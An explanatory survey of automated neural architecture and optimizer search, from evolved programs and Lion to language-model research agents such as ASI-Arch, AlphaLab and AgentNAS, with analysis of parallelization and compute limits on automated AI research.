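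The less restricted experiments searched for programs that could tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images, such as cats and trucks. They ran 10,000 processes for five days. Each process could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, which was possible only because the tasks were tiny. At that rate, one experiment would cover between 9 and 43 trillion programs, including duplicates that the software recognized and skipped.

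In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best one reached 84.06% accuracy on the full-size images, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network. The team had tuned that network with as much computation as the search and its tuning had used. The best program used techniques that researchers already knew: adding noise to its inputs, multiplying inputs with each other, rescaling its gradients to a fixed length and summing its weights over the course of training.

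People still wrote the loop that alternates Predict and Learn, chose the operations and the tasks, and afterwards tuned the constants and worked out by hand what the code was doing. The programs handled one example at a time, which ruled out methods that compare examples within a batch, and the search space could not represent convolutions. Five days of search on 10,000 processor cores rediscovered some useful ideas from earlier decades, but the resulting programs were still far from a modern image network.

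### The Lion optimizer

The same line of work produced a more practical result when Google researchers narrowed the target. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the usual choice is Adam, which people designed in 2014. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over programs for a better rule and, after simplifying the result, obtained Lion:

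$$c = \beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\, g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\operatorname{sign}(c) + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1 - \beta_2)\, g$$

*g* is the current gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* shrinks large weights. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) explains that the sign makes the update the same size for every weight. If β₁ is 0.9, *m* is 0.2 and *g* is −1, then *c* is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08 and, ignoring *λ*, the weight falls by *η*. It would fall by the same amount if *c* were 80. Lion needs less memory than Adam, which also keeps a running average of squared gradients.

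Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet by up to 2% and cut the compute for training on a larger image collection by up to a factor of five. Lion performed similarly to Adam or better on language models. They also found that the gain was small or not statistically significant in some cases, and said that Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search ads.

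Independent tests on language models were less favorable. Jean Kaddour and colleagues, in *No Train No Gain* (2023), gave several methods the same computing budget and found that Lion's gains vanished against a baseline whose learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of training. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) compared carefully tuned optimizers and found that Lion and Adam performed about equally well. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, values Lion as a short rule that people can read and analyze, but warns that rules found on small tasks need careful checking at full scale.

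### What current open models took from search

Open language models have settled on a common architecture, and people designed nearly all of it. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as rotary position encoding, grouped-query attention, SwiGLU and RMS normalization, and names Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral as families that use this kind of network. Rotary encoding marks a word's position by rotating its query and key, and grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several attention operations share keys and values.

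SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer introduced in 2020, combines an existing gating method with the activation function swish. Swish multiplies *x* by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *x*. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found it in 2017 with an automatic search over activation functions, though other researchers had proposed the same function without a search earlier that year. This single activation function is the most widely used product of search in today's language models.

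Primer's squared ReLU is less widely used. NVIDIA used it in its Nemotron-4 models, and Zhao and colleagues tested it against SwiGLU. They trained 19 variants of a Llama-style network with 1.2 billion parameters on the same data and settings, and averaged each variant's scores on 12 language tests. Squared ReLU scored 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for SwiGLU. Three runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the 0.5-point lead looks real when considered alone, but it is not significant after correcting for the 19 variants tested.

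Only two variants passed that correction, both designed by people, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters. All seven promising variants that the team successfully trained at that size, including squared ReLU, beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the team trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven look better than they are.

### Searching over the layers of a trained model

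Training thousands of large language models from scratch would take too much compute, so recent searches start with a trained model and replace parts of it. NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (2024) began with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers. For each layer, the team prepared substitutes that needed less compute, such as attention with fewer keys and values, a narrower feed-forward block, or nothing. They trained each substitute separately to reproduce the output of the part it would replace, so the training could run in parallel.

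The team then measured how much quality each substitute lost and how much time and memory it saved. A standard optimization program chose one option per layer to lose as little quality as possible within set limits on speed and memory. This treats the losses as if they added up across layers, so the assembled network needed more training to work well as a whole. The resulting network had 51 billion parameters, ran 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4% of its accuracy on benchmarks. In 2025 NVIDIA used the same method for two of its Llama-Nemotron models, the larger of which came from a Llama with 405 billion parameters.

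This search is unusually parallel. Its many substitutes train in parallel in a single round, and only the final training has to wait until the choice among them is made. This is possible because the trained model provides a target for every layer to match, which a search from scratch doesn't have.

*Jet-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, applied a similar idea to attention. Full attention compares every word with all earlier ones, so it becomes slow on long texts. Researchers had designed several faster kinds, called linear attention, that keep a fixed-size summary instead. The team took a trained Qwen model, froze its feed-forward blocks and searched for the few layers where full attention mattered most. For the other layers, they compared existing kinds of linear attention, designed a new one by hand, and used a second search to set its sizes according to measured speed. The 2-billion-parameter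 version was about as accurate as open models of similar size and generated very long texts up to about 50 times as fast.

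## Language models as designers of the experiments, 2025 to 2026

NVIDIA's searches chose among parts that people had designed in advance. A language model can instead edit the program that defines a network, so the search space becomes any code that runs, including operations such as self-attention that the cell searches could not express. Its proposals can also be better informed than the random mutations of an evolutionary search, because it has learned from published papers and code and can read the results of earlier trials before proposing the next one.

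Human ideas still enter these searches through the language model's training data and the papers it looks up, whereas they entered the NASNet search through its list of 13 operations. People still choose the task, the starting network, the size limits and the score to improve.

### One experiment, step by step

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave a research problem to a single agent, a language model that can run programs and use other tools. The problem was to design a vision transformer whose attention compares channels instead of image patches. Each experiment followed the same loop:

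1. Read the log of earlier experiments and, in later phases, search the literature.
2. Propose one change, with a written reason for expecting it to help.
3. Edit the code, check the network's size and computation, and add the plan to the log.
4. Submit one training job and stop until it finishes.
5. Read the accuracy and record it with a short interpretation.
6. Keep the change if the accuracy is the best so far. Otherwise, restore the previous code.

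The agent's first change added a feed-forward block, a part of every standard transformer, to each attention block. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to 91%, so the agent kept the change and built on it. Over about ten weeks, the agent ran roughly a hundred experiments and used 2,400 GPU-hours (100 GPU-days). It ran the experiments one at a time, whereas Zoph and Le's first search ran 16 rounds of 800 candidates each.

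Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, follows the same keep-or-revert rule. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which a language model proposes a change, trains the network, and keeps or reverts the change according to the score. The network is itself a language model, and its score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using its predictions (bits per byte, where lower is better).

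### ASI-Arch and its hundred designs

ASI-Arch ran on a much larger scale, with 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 830 GPU-days. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) announced 106 "innovative, state-of-the-art" designs for linear attention. They compared these to a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that had surprised human players. A later version of the paper has a plainer title and lists 105 designs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also reports 1,773 rounds, but claims only that 105 architectures surpassed a baseline called DeltaNet.

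The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network that stores pairs of keys and values in a matrix of fixed size. For each new word, DeltaNet looks up the value the matrix returns for that word's key, then writes a correction toward the right value. If the matrix returns 3, the right value is 5 and the write strength is 0.5, the correction is 1, and the same key will return 4 next time. Gated DeltaNet, a later human improvement, also lets old contents fade.

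Each ASI-Arch experiment draws on a pool of the 50 best designs so far. The program picks one of the top ten at random as the parent and four of the others as examples. A language model then rewrites the parent's code, using summaries of earlier results and notes from published papers. Further checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or that let the network see future words. The program trains a version with 20 million parameters, sends any error messages back to the language model for repair, and scores the result:

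$$\text{Fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{loss}) + \sigma(\Delta_{benchmark}) + \text{LLM}_{judge}\right]$$

The first two terms compare the candidate's loss and test accuracy with the baseline's, and σ maps each difference to a number between 0 and 1. The third term is a language model's rating of the design, on a scale where DeltaNet gets 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet gets 10. Two candidates with identical test results but ratings of 5 and 10 would differ in fitness by 0.19. The team included this term to discourage designs that score well on loss and accuracy without being better, but it also lets a design that looks impressive outrank one that works better.

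Many experiments ran in parallel. The pool stayed fixed for the first 200 experiments and then changed after every 50, so results could guide later experiments about 32 times. NASNet's search had about 44 rounds.

The team then trained larger versions of promising designs, with 340 million parameters each, on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test score is an average over seven language tests.

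| Network | Test score | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 41.16% | 3.506 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 42.10% | 3.477 |
| The 105 ASI-Arch designs | 42.37% to 44.58% | 3.400 to 3.469 |

The best design beat Gated DeltaNet by 2.5 points and the weakest by 0.3. These designs were selected as winners, so luck inflates their scores. But all 105 designs also had a lower training loss than both baselines, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

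Extra computation may explain more of the difference, because every network trained on the same amount of text rather than for the same time. At 1.3 billion parameters, the five designs the team measured trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text in the time these designs took.

Scores from the small networks also only roughly predicted scores from the larger ones. The design with the highest test score at 20 million parameters led Gated DeltaNet by 4.1 points at that size, but by 1.3 at 340 million. The design that scored highest at 340 million had led Gated DeltaNet by 0.4 points at 20 million.

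Liu, Nan and colleagues also claimed to have found the first "scaling law for scientific discovery", based on the number of successful designs rising in a straight line with computing time. But about 6% of the experiments produced a design that counted as a success, and a search with a constant 6% success rate would also give a straight line, even if it never learned anything. The count also doesn't show whether the best design kept improving.

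In its own analysis, the team traced 52% of the ideas to published research, 38% to the results of earlier experiments, and only 10% to neither. Among the 105 winners, the share from earlier experiments was higher, at 45%, and the share from neither was lower, at 7%. Most of the winners used gates and convolutions, both familiar parts.

Some of the search's findings carried over to other networks. The program summarized the 105 designs as rules and used them to modify three other kinds of language network. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA had been well behind the other two, and the rules brought it roughly level with them.

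### Agents against random search and simpler loops

The table above has no random baseline for ASI-Arch, but a much larger set of experiments includes one. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments that two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days to design models that detect collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment, the agents chose one of six pretrained networks to extract features from the frames, one of five designs to combine the features over time, and a training recipe.

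The score is average precision, which is 1 when every collision video ranks ahead of all the others. Li reports that the agents reached 0.985 after 50 experiments and random search reached 0.965.

| Search | After 50 | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they worked | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| The agents' experiments in random order | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Random search from scratch | 0.965 | 0.975 | – |

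The two methods did not use equal compute, because the agents' count starts after the last of several software repairs. By then the agents had already run about 7,500 experiments and seen the results, while random search started with no earlier results. The second row is not evidence against the agents, because if their later proposals were better, shuffling the order would move some of those earlier.

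The scores also conflict with the paper's main result, a best average precision of 0.9245 for the whole campaign. The paper does not explain how the agents could have reached 0.985 within 50 experiments. The experiment counts are also inconsistent. According to Li, silent software errors affected about 8,975 experiments and 3,003 more ran after the final repair, which adds up to more than the total of 10,469.

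The software had serious errors. It ignored the agents' choice of loss function, always used the same pooling method, and scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. The agents fixed most of the crashes, but people had to find the errors that didn't cause one. The validation set had only 177 videos, so the best of thousands of scores probably reflects a good deal of luck.

Li also argues that the agents did real architecture search, since architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. That share fell to 50% when each architecture had an equal number of experiments. Most of architecture's share came from the choice of pretrained network, and V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, scored far higher than the others. Among the experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the design that combined the features explained only 3.5% of the variation. The agents spent their first ten days on networks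 trained on still images, whereas a random draw from Li's list of six networks would pick V-JEPA 2 about one time in six.

Hogan and colleagues at Morgan Stanley ran a more controlled test. Their system, AlphaLab, studies the data and literature before it starts and keeps notes on what has worked. They compared it with an autoresearch-style loop at training a language model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on one GPU. Each system had 50 experiments.

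| System | Language model that designs | Best bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no loop | GPT-5.2 | 1.248 |
| Keep-or-revert loop | GPT-5.2 | 1.020 |
| AlphaLab, five runs | GPT-5.2 | 0.964 to 1.020 |
| AlphaLab without its notes | GPT-5.2 | 0.994 |
| AlphaLab without the initial study | GPT-5.2 | 1.091 |
| AlphaLab | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 |

The loop did much better than a single proposal, although only three of its 50 changes helped. AlphaLab did better still on average, at 0.994, but its worst run only tied with the loop. The loop ran only once, so another run might have closed or widened the gap. AlphaLab also had the benefit of its initial study and cost about three times as much in language-model fees.

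The five full runs show how much chance affects the result. Their average was 0.994, the same as the result without notes. Hogan and colleagues say that removing the notes made the result 2.5% worse, but that figure comes from comparing it with one good run at 0.970. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 changed the result much more, to well outside the range of the five runs. The test did not include random search or a standard tuner, so it doesn't measure the advantage of using a language model.

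The ASI-Arch team also compared its system with OpenEvolve, a simpler, general program for evolving code. Both used the same language model and had 120 attempts. On a set of language tests, ASI-Arch reached 35.0%, OpenEvolve 34.1% and DeltaNet 32.1%. About 45 of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid network, compared with 10 of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-Arch also had more chances to get a high score by luck.

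### An ordinary search inside a model's design

AgentNAS divides the work between a language model and a conventional search. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, argue that language models are good at proposing whole networks but don't systematically test how several choices interact. Their method has three phases:

1. The model proposes up to eight architectures at a time, with training recipes, and sees their scores after short training runs. It stops after at most 160 trials.
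2. The model turns the best network into a template with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot.
3. Aging evolution, the method behind AmoebaNet, tries up to 160 combinations.

A template with four slots and eight alternatives for each already allows 8⁴ = 4,096 networks. The largest template allows about 10¹⁸.

In single runs, AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from image recognition to fluid flow. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with ten random seeds for six of the tasks. The table gives average errors.

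| Task | Best published result | Model's best proposal | After conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (images mapped onto a sphere) | 48.23% | 47.42% | 45.21% |
| CIFARTile (grids of small images) | 7.72% | 10.34% | 9.09% |
| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 31.17% | 36.59% | 34.59% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 6.37% | 8.10% | 8.21% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.0080 | 0.0057 | 0.0066 |
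| Language | 2.08% | 1.64% | 2.10% |

Conventional search significantly improved results on the first three tasks and did not help on the others. The averages were weaker than the single runs. On Language, for instance, the single run had an error of 0.49%, but the average was slightly worse than the published result. The full procedure beat the best published result on two of these six tasks.

The team also compared the two methods at equal budgets. The language model found good designs quickly, but its proposals then stopped improving. At that point, the team either gave it more trials or spent the same number on conventional search. Switching to conventional search produced better networks on several combinations of task and model.

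Aging evolution was not essential, because random search in the same template did about as well, winning on three of the six tasks. Random search reached an 11.28% error on CIFARTile with 160 trials. In an earlier search space built from basic operations, its error was 69.10% even with 1,000 trials. The improvement is mostly due to the search space, as in the random-baseline tests of 2019, but here a language model built that space. The two random searches also used different training recipes, so the space may not explain the entire gap.

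The training recipe probably contributed less than the architecture in this case. The model's first architecture for CIFARTile had an error of 69.64%. Tuning only its recipe for 160 trials lowered the error to 57.23%, while changing both architecture and recipe lowered it to 11.20%. Architecture mattered more on five of the six tasks. Yang's group had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, probably because the DARTS space contained few bad networks, while the model's first guess on an unfamiliar task could be very bad.

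Weaker language models could still propose good networks, but some failed to build a usable template. With the open model Qwen3.6, the conventional search made the network worse on five of the six tasks, and some of the alternatives Qwen3.6 had written were defective.

### Plateaus, anchoring and changes of scale

The agent that designed the channel-attention network also made rapid progress and then slowed down. Safdar and Saadeldin divide its first 42 experiments into three periods:

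| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

The feed-forward block from the first experiment accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. During the long third period, the agent kept proposing plausible adjustments to settings. Almost none of them helped, and the agent did not identify the need for a different kind of idea.

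This plateau ended after people gave the agent access to the literature and let it make larger changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The instructions changed at the same time, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the improvement.

The agent also tended to keep modifying its best design. On ImageNet, its most successful change reduced the computation needed for channel attention by compressing it, an idea from the published Linformer network. The next five experiments were variations on that block, and all failed. The agent's notes included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small modification.

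Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this behavior to the keep-or-revert rule, which allows only one current design and rejects any change that does not help immediately. This rule would have rejected the temporary loss of accuracy on the way to ConvNeXt. But it does not explain another pattern they saw, in which the agent made cautious proposals for several turns after an ambitious experiment failed, even when its instructions allowed another ambitious one.

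All of this comes from a single run of one agent on one problem. Safdar and Saadeldin expect the same patterns to appear with other agents and problems, but they cannot confirm that without parallel studies.

Some of the agent's early findings reversed when it moved from a 5.8-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 to a 22-million-parameter one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes:

| Change to the recipe | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
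|---|---|---|
| Blend pairs of training images (mixup) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Soften the correct labels | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Stop skipping layers at random | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The agent carried over its old settings without checking them and retested them only after people told it to. The effects of softer labels are small, and each figure comes from comparing single runs, so chance might explain them. The other two reversals are larger. Bello's team had found the same problem with human design rules.

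Progress was slowest on ImageNet, the largest dataset. The agent ran 18 experiments there and kept two changes, which raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The gain is hard to credit to a better design, because the network also grew from 22.2 to 26.6 million parameters. The team stopped the project without giving the final network the longer training it had given the starting one.

### A team of agents with different backgrounds

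In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such plateaus by using 16 agents instead of one. All used GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes and shared their results. Up to eight could work in parallel, but they had to propose ideas one at a time to avoid repeating each other.

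The team had 80 turns. After every agent had taken one, a formula chose who went next:

$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

Here *r̄_i* is agent *i*'s average improvement on the team's best network, *N_i* is its number of turns, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. Recent turns count for more in both *r̄_i* and *N_i*. The agent with the highest *A_i* goes next. The second term is a bonus that is larger for agents with fewer turns. If all turns counted equally and the team had taken 40, the bonus would be 1.92*c* for an agent with one turn and 0.96*c* for an agent with four.

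The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design from 2026, and used networks with 150 million parameters. The team then trained a version of the best design with 1.3 billion parameters. Unlike in the ASI-Arch comparison, the team gave every network the same amount of computation, so networks that needed more computation per word trained on less text.

| Network | Tokens | WikiText perplexity | Common-sense tests | Synthetic retrieval | Real retrieval |
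|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0B | 16.27 | 53.73% | 54.99% | 33.17% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2B | 16.05 | 53.90% | 59.11% | 32.47% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.2B | 16.05 | 52.65% | 66.86% | 32.52% |
| The agents' design | 87.2B | 15.74 | 54.53% | 67.29% | 33.41% |

The agents' design did best on every measure. It beat the best human design in each accuracy column by 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is a small lead for results with no repeated runs. Still, it kept its advantage in a network almost nine times as large as those in the search, without extra computation.

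The organization of the team seemed to matter. On a scale where Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 0, the full team's best design scored 1.04. The best score was 0.76 when agents took turns in a fixed order, 0.56 without their private notes, and 0.54 without special backgrounds. The team without backgrounds found its best design on turn 22, while the full team found its best on turn 68. But each arrangement ran only once, and identical searches can differ widely, as AlphaLab's five runs had shown.

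The choice of score also affected the result. When the agents tried only to improve next-word prediction, their best design did much better on one text collection, LAMBADA, but worse on WikiText, common-sense tests and retrieval. Liu, An and colleagues point out that autoresearch relies on a single prediction score.

Four agents developed the winning design in sequence. An agent with a background in linear attention added a vector to the matrix memory to hold information useful for every query. Another let the network learn what the vector should represent, and an agent with a background in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. The next revision updated the matrix before the vector, which improved word prediction but hurt reasoning and retrieval. An agent with a background in predictive representations studied that result and reversed the order, so the vector corrects part of each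 error first and the matrix fits what remains.

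## Whether parallel trials can replace a sequence of insights

The agents that designed this linear-attention network could run eight experiments at once, but their winning design came from a chain of revisions, each building on earlier results. The large architecture searches of 2016 to 2018 ran far more trials in parallel than many later agent searches, but fewer successive rounds of training. Some of the trade-off between parallel trials and successive rounds is simple arithmetic, and some depends on what researchers learn between trials.

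### Counting the rounds

Dividing the number of candidates by the number in training at once gives a rough serial depth for each search.

| Search | Candidates | Trained at once | Rounds | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's first image search | 12,800 | 800 | 16 | 42 hours |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 450 | 44 | 2 hours |
| Aging evolution | 20,000 | 450 | 44 | 4 hours |
| Random search, with enough machines | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | one training run |

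The 42 hours may be too high, because the 28 days reported for Zoph and Le's work may cover more than one search.

The division treats each search as if all its machines started and finished together, which they did not. In Zoph and Le's search, each of the 100 controller copies sent in an update as soon as its own eight candidates had finished, so the shared controller weights changed 12,800 / 8 = 1,600 times. But while one copy waited for its candidates, the other 99 sent in about 99 updates, none of which could influence candidates that were already training. A chain of candidates, each influenced by the result of the one before, was about 16 links long on average. Copies whose candidates finished faster had longer chains.

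Even the widest searches were partly sequential because their controllers and populations learned from earlier rounds, so their results can't show what parallel trials achieve alone. Random search is a closer test. When Google gave it the same 20,000 trials as the controller-based and population-based methods, it finished about half a point behind them.

A round of search also differs from a step in human research. The round updates a controller's probabilities for the options on a fixed list, while a diagnosis such as the one behind ResNet changes which networks people consider at all. It is therefore not obvious whether sixteen rounds are worth more or less than one such diagnosis.

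### The expected best of many draws

Suppose a search draws *N* architectures at random, and their accuracies follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy of the best one is

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows very slowly, because each further step up the curve is much rarer than the last. The random cells that Yu's team trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean accuracy of 96.44% and a standard deviation of 0.19 points, which gives the following:

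| Draws | *c_N* | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 96.44% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 96.73% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 97.06% |
| 20,000 | 4.0 | 97.20% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 97.36% |

The first ten random draws raise the expected best result by 0.29 points. Going from 20,000 draws to a million, fifty times as many, raises it by 0.16. The average ENAS result in Yu's experiment (96.79%) equals the expected best of about 20 random draws, and the average NAO result (96.86%) equals the expected best of fewer than 50.

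The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, that the bell curve holds even for the best architectures, and that the search can tell exactly which architecture is best. All three assumptions favor the search. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the last assumption can be corrected for by multiplying the expected gain by the correlation between an architecture's score and its true accuracy.

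Accuracy is fairly highly correlated between separate training runs of the same architecture. In the DARTS space, random seeds accounted for about a quarter of the variance in accuracy among architectures. If the same is true here, a quarter of the gain is due to luck and disappears when the winner is retrained, so 20,000 draws give about 97.0% instead of 97.2%.

Shared weights rank candidates far less accurately, so a search that relies on them gains little from testing more candidates. On NAS-Bench-101, their rank correlation with the true order was 0.195, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.30 if the values are normally distributed. At that correlation, picking the top scorer from 20,000 candidates works about as well, on average, as picking the best of five or six with perfect scores.

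The bell curve may also overestimate the accuracy of the best architectures. For the 214 random architectures that Yang's team trained, it predicts a best accuracy of about 97.7% and a worst of about 96.4%. The actual best was 97.56% and the actual worst was 96.18%, so bad architectures spread further from the mean than good ones. One sample of 214 is too small to establish the distribution's shape, and nobody has fully trained 20,000 networks from that space to check.

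### Moving the whole curve

A better search space or training recipe raises μ, which improves every draw. Adding cutout, a data augmentation method that needs no search to apply, lowered the error of the small NASNet-A by 0.76 points. The table gives the same gain for 20,000 perfectly measured draws. The two figures come from different networks, but they suggest that one idea about data augmentation can reduce error about as much as a very large search.

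The results for randomly wired networks support the same point about architecture. Average ImageNet accuracy ranged from 70.7% to 73.8% across the generators that Xie's team first tested, while networks from one generator usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Even with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of 20,000 networks from the worst generator would be expected to reach about 72.3%, which is 1.5 points below a single average network from the best generator.

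If the search space leaves out an operation such as self-attention, the search cannot find a network that uses it, however many trials it runs.

But finding the better space can also involve a wide search, as it did for RegNet. The calculation compares many draws from a fixed curve with a move to a new one. It does not show that only a person, or only a sequential process, can make that move.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

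The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes a more general argument about parallel research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell distinguishes making goods from finding ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can produce at least twice as much by doing everything twice. Two research teams that do the same work produce only one idea between them, because a second copy of a design is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

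Standard models of economic growth allow for diminishing returns to research, but in them enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets people or machines divide, coordinate and recombine research. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, adding another million would not speed up its research.

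The argument matters most if AI automates AI research, since better algorithms would then allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. The conventional result holds, and progress can accelerate explosively.
- It improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still explodes, but later and more slowly.
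- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

He does not estimate which case is most likely, and writes that researchers have barely studied the question.

Trammell also considers running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best. His example is a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, which has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

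His article doesn't mention architecture search, but the same calculation applies to it with smaller numbers. The NASNet space has about 10²⁸ architectures, and each candidate took about a tenth of a GPU-day. A billion GPUs would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ years to try them all.

Researchers have tested every architecture in one much smaller search space, NAS-Bench-101, and with enough machines they could have done it in a single round. Even unlimited parallel trials in that space could therefore improve accuracy by at most 0.66 points over what random search typically found with 2,000 trials, and by at most 1.2 points over a cell like ResNet's.

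Trammell names two bottlenecks in AI research. One is serial depth, because some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires better technology, such as faster chips. The other is coordination, because researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating plans.

Architecture search largely avoids the second bottleneck. Random candidates in a large space are rarely the same, and a program can score each one without discussion. This made it easy to use 800 GPUs at once and makes these searches a favorable test for parallel trials. The agents that designed linear attention were harder to coordinate and had to take turns proposing ideas.

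Better methods can also reduce the number of sequential steps a search needs. Wen's team built a predictor that matched a much longer evolutionary search after only two rounds of training. In Trammell's terms, this human-designed predictor is an improvement in parallelization technology.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and logs directly. He thinks this could bring a large but limited one-time jump. However, copies also tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes measuring the limits by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and observing when extra agents start to duplicate work. The published architecture searches only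 partly substitute for that experiment, because they vary the number of trials while the quality of the thinking behind each trial stays about the same.

### Compute, insight and the ceiling on either one

A related dispute is about whether the need for experiments limits research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI systems could improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Sceptics reply that machine learning is empirical, so however many AI researchers a company has, they must test their ideas, and tests take compute.

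Economists describe such limits with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of progress, *L* is research labor, *K* is compute, and both inputs equal 1 today. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can substitute for the other. If ρ is negative and *K* stays at 1, *Y* approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) as *L* grows without limit.

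| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times today's | none |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Most estimates of ρ from the wider economy lie between −1.2 and −0.15. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, which would stop an explosion early. Davidson argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. The economic studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while this question involves factors of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster at thinking. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments can grow even if compute does not.

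Some sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson replies that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He describes the whole analysis as quick and uncertain.

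Davidson does not discuss architecture search either, but the formula applies to it in reverse. Zoph and Le ran many more trials with hardly any more thought behind each one. Since the formula treats compute and insight alike, it also limits what more compute can achieve when insight stays fixed. The small gains from wide searches in narrow spaces are consistent with that limit.

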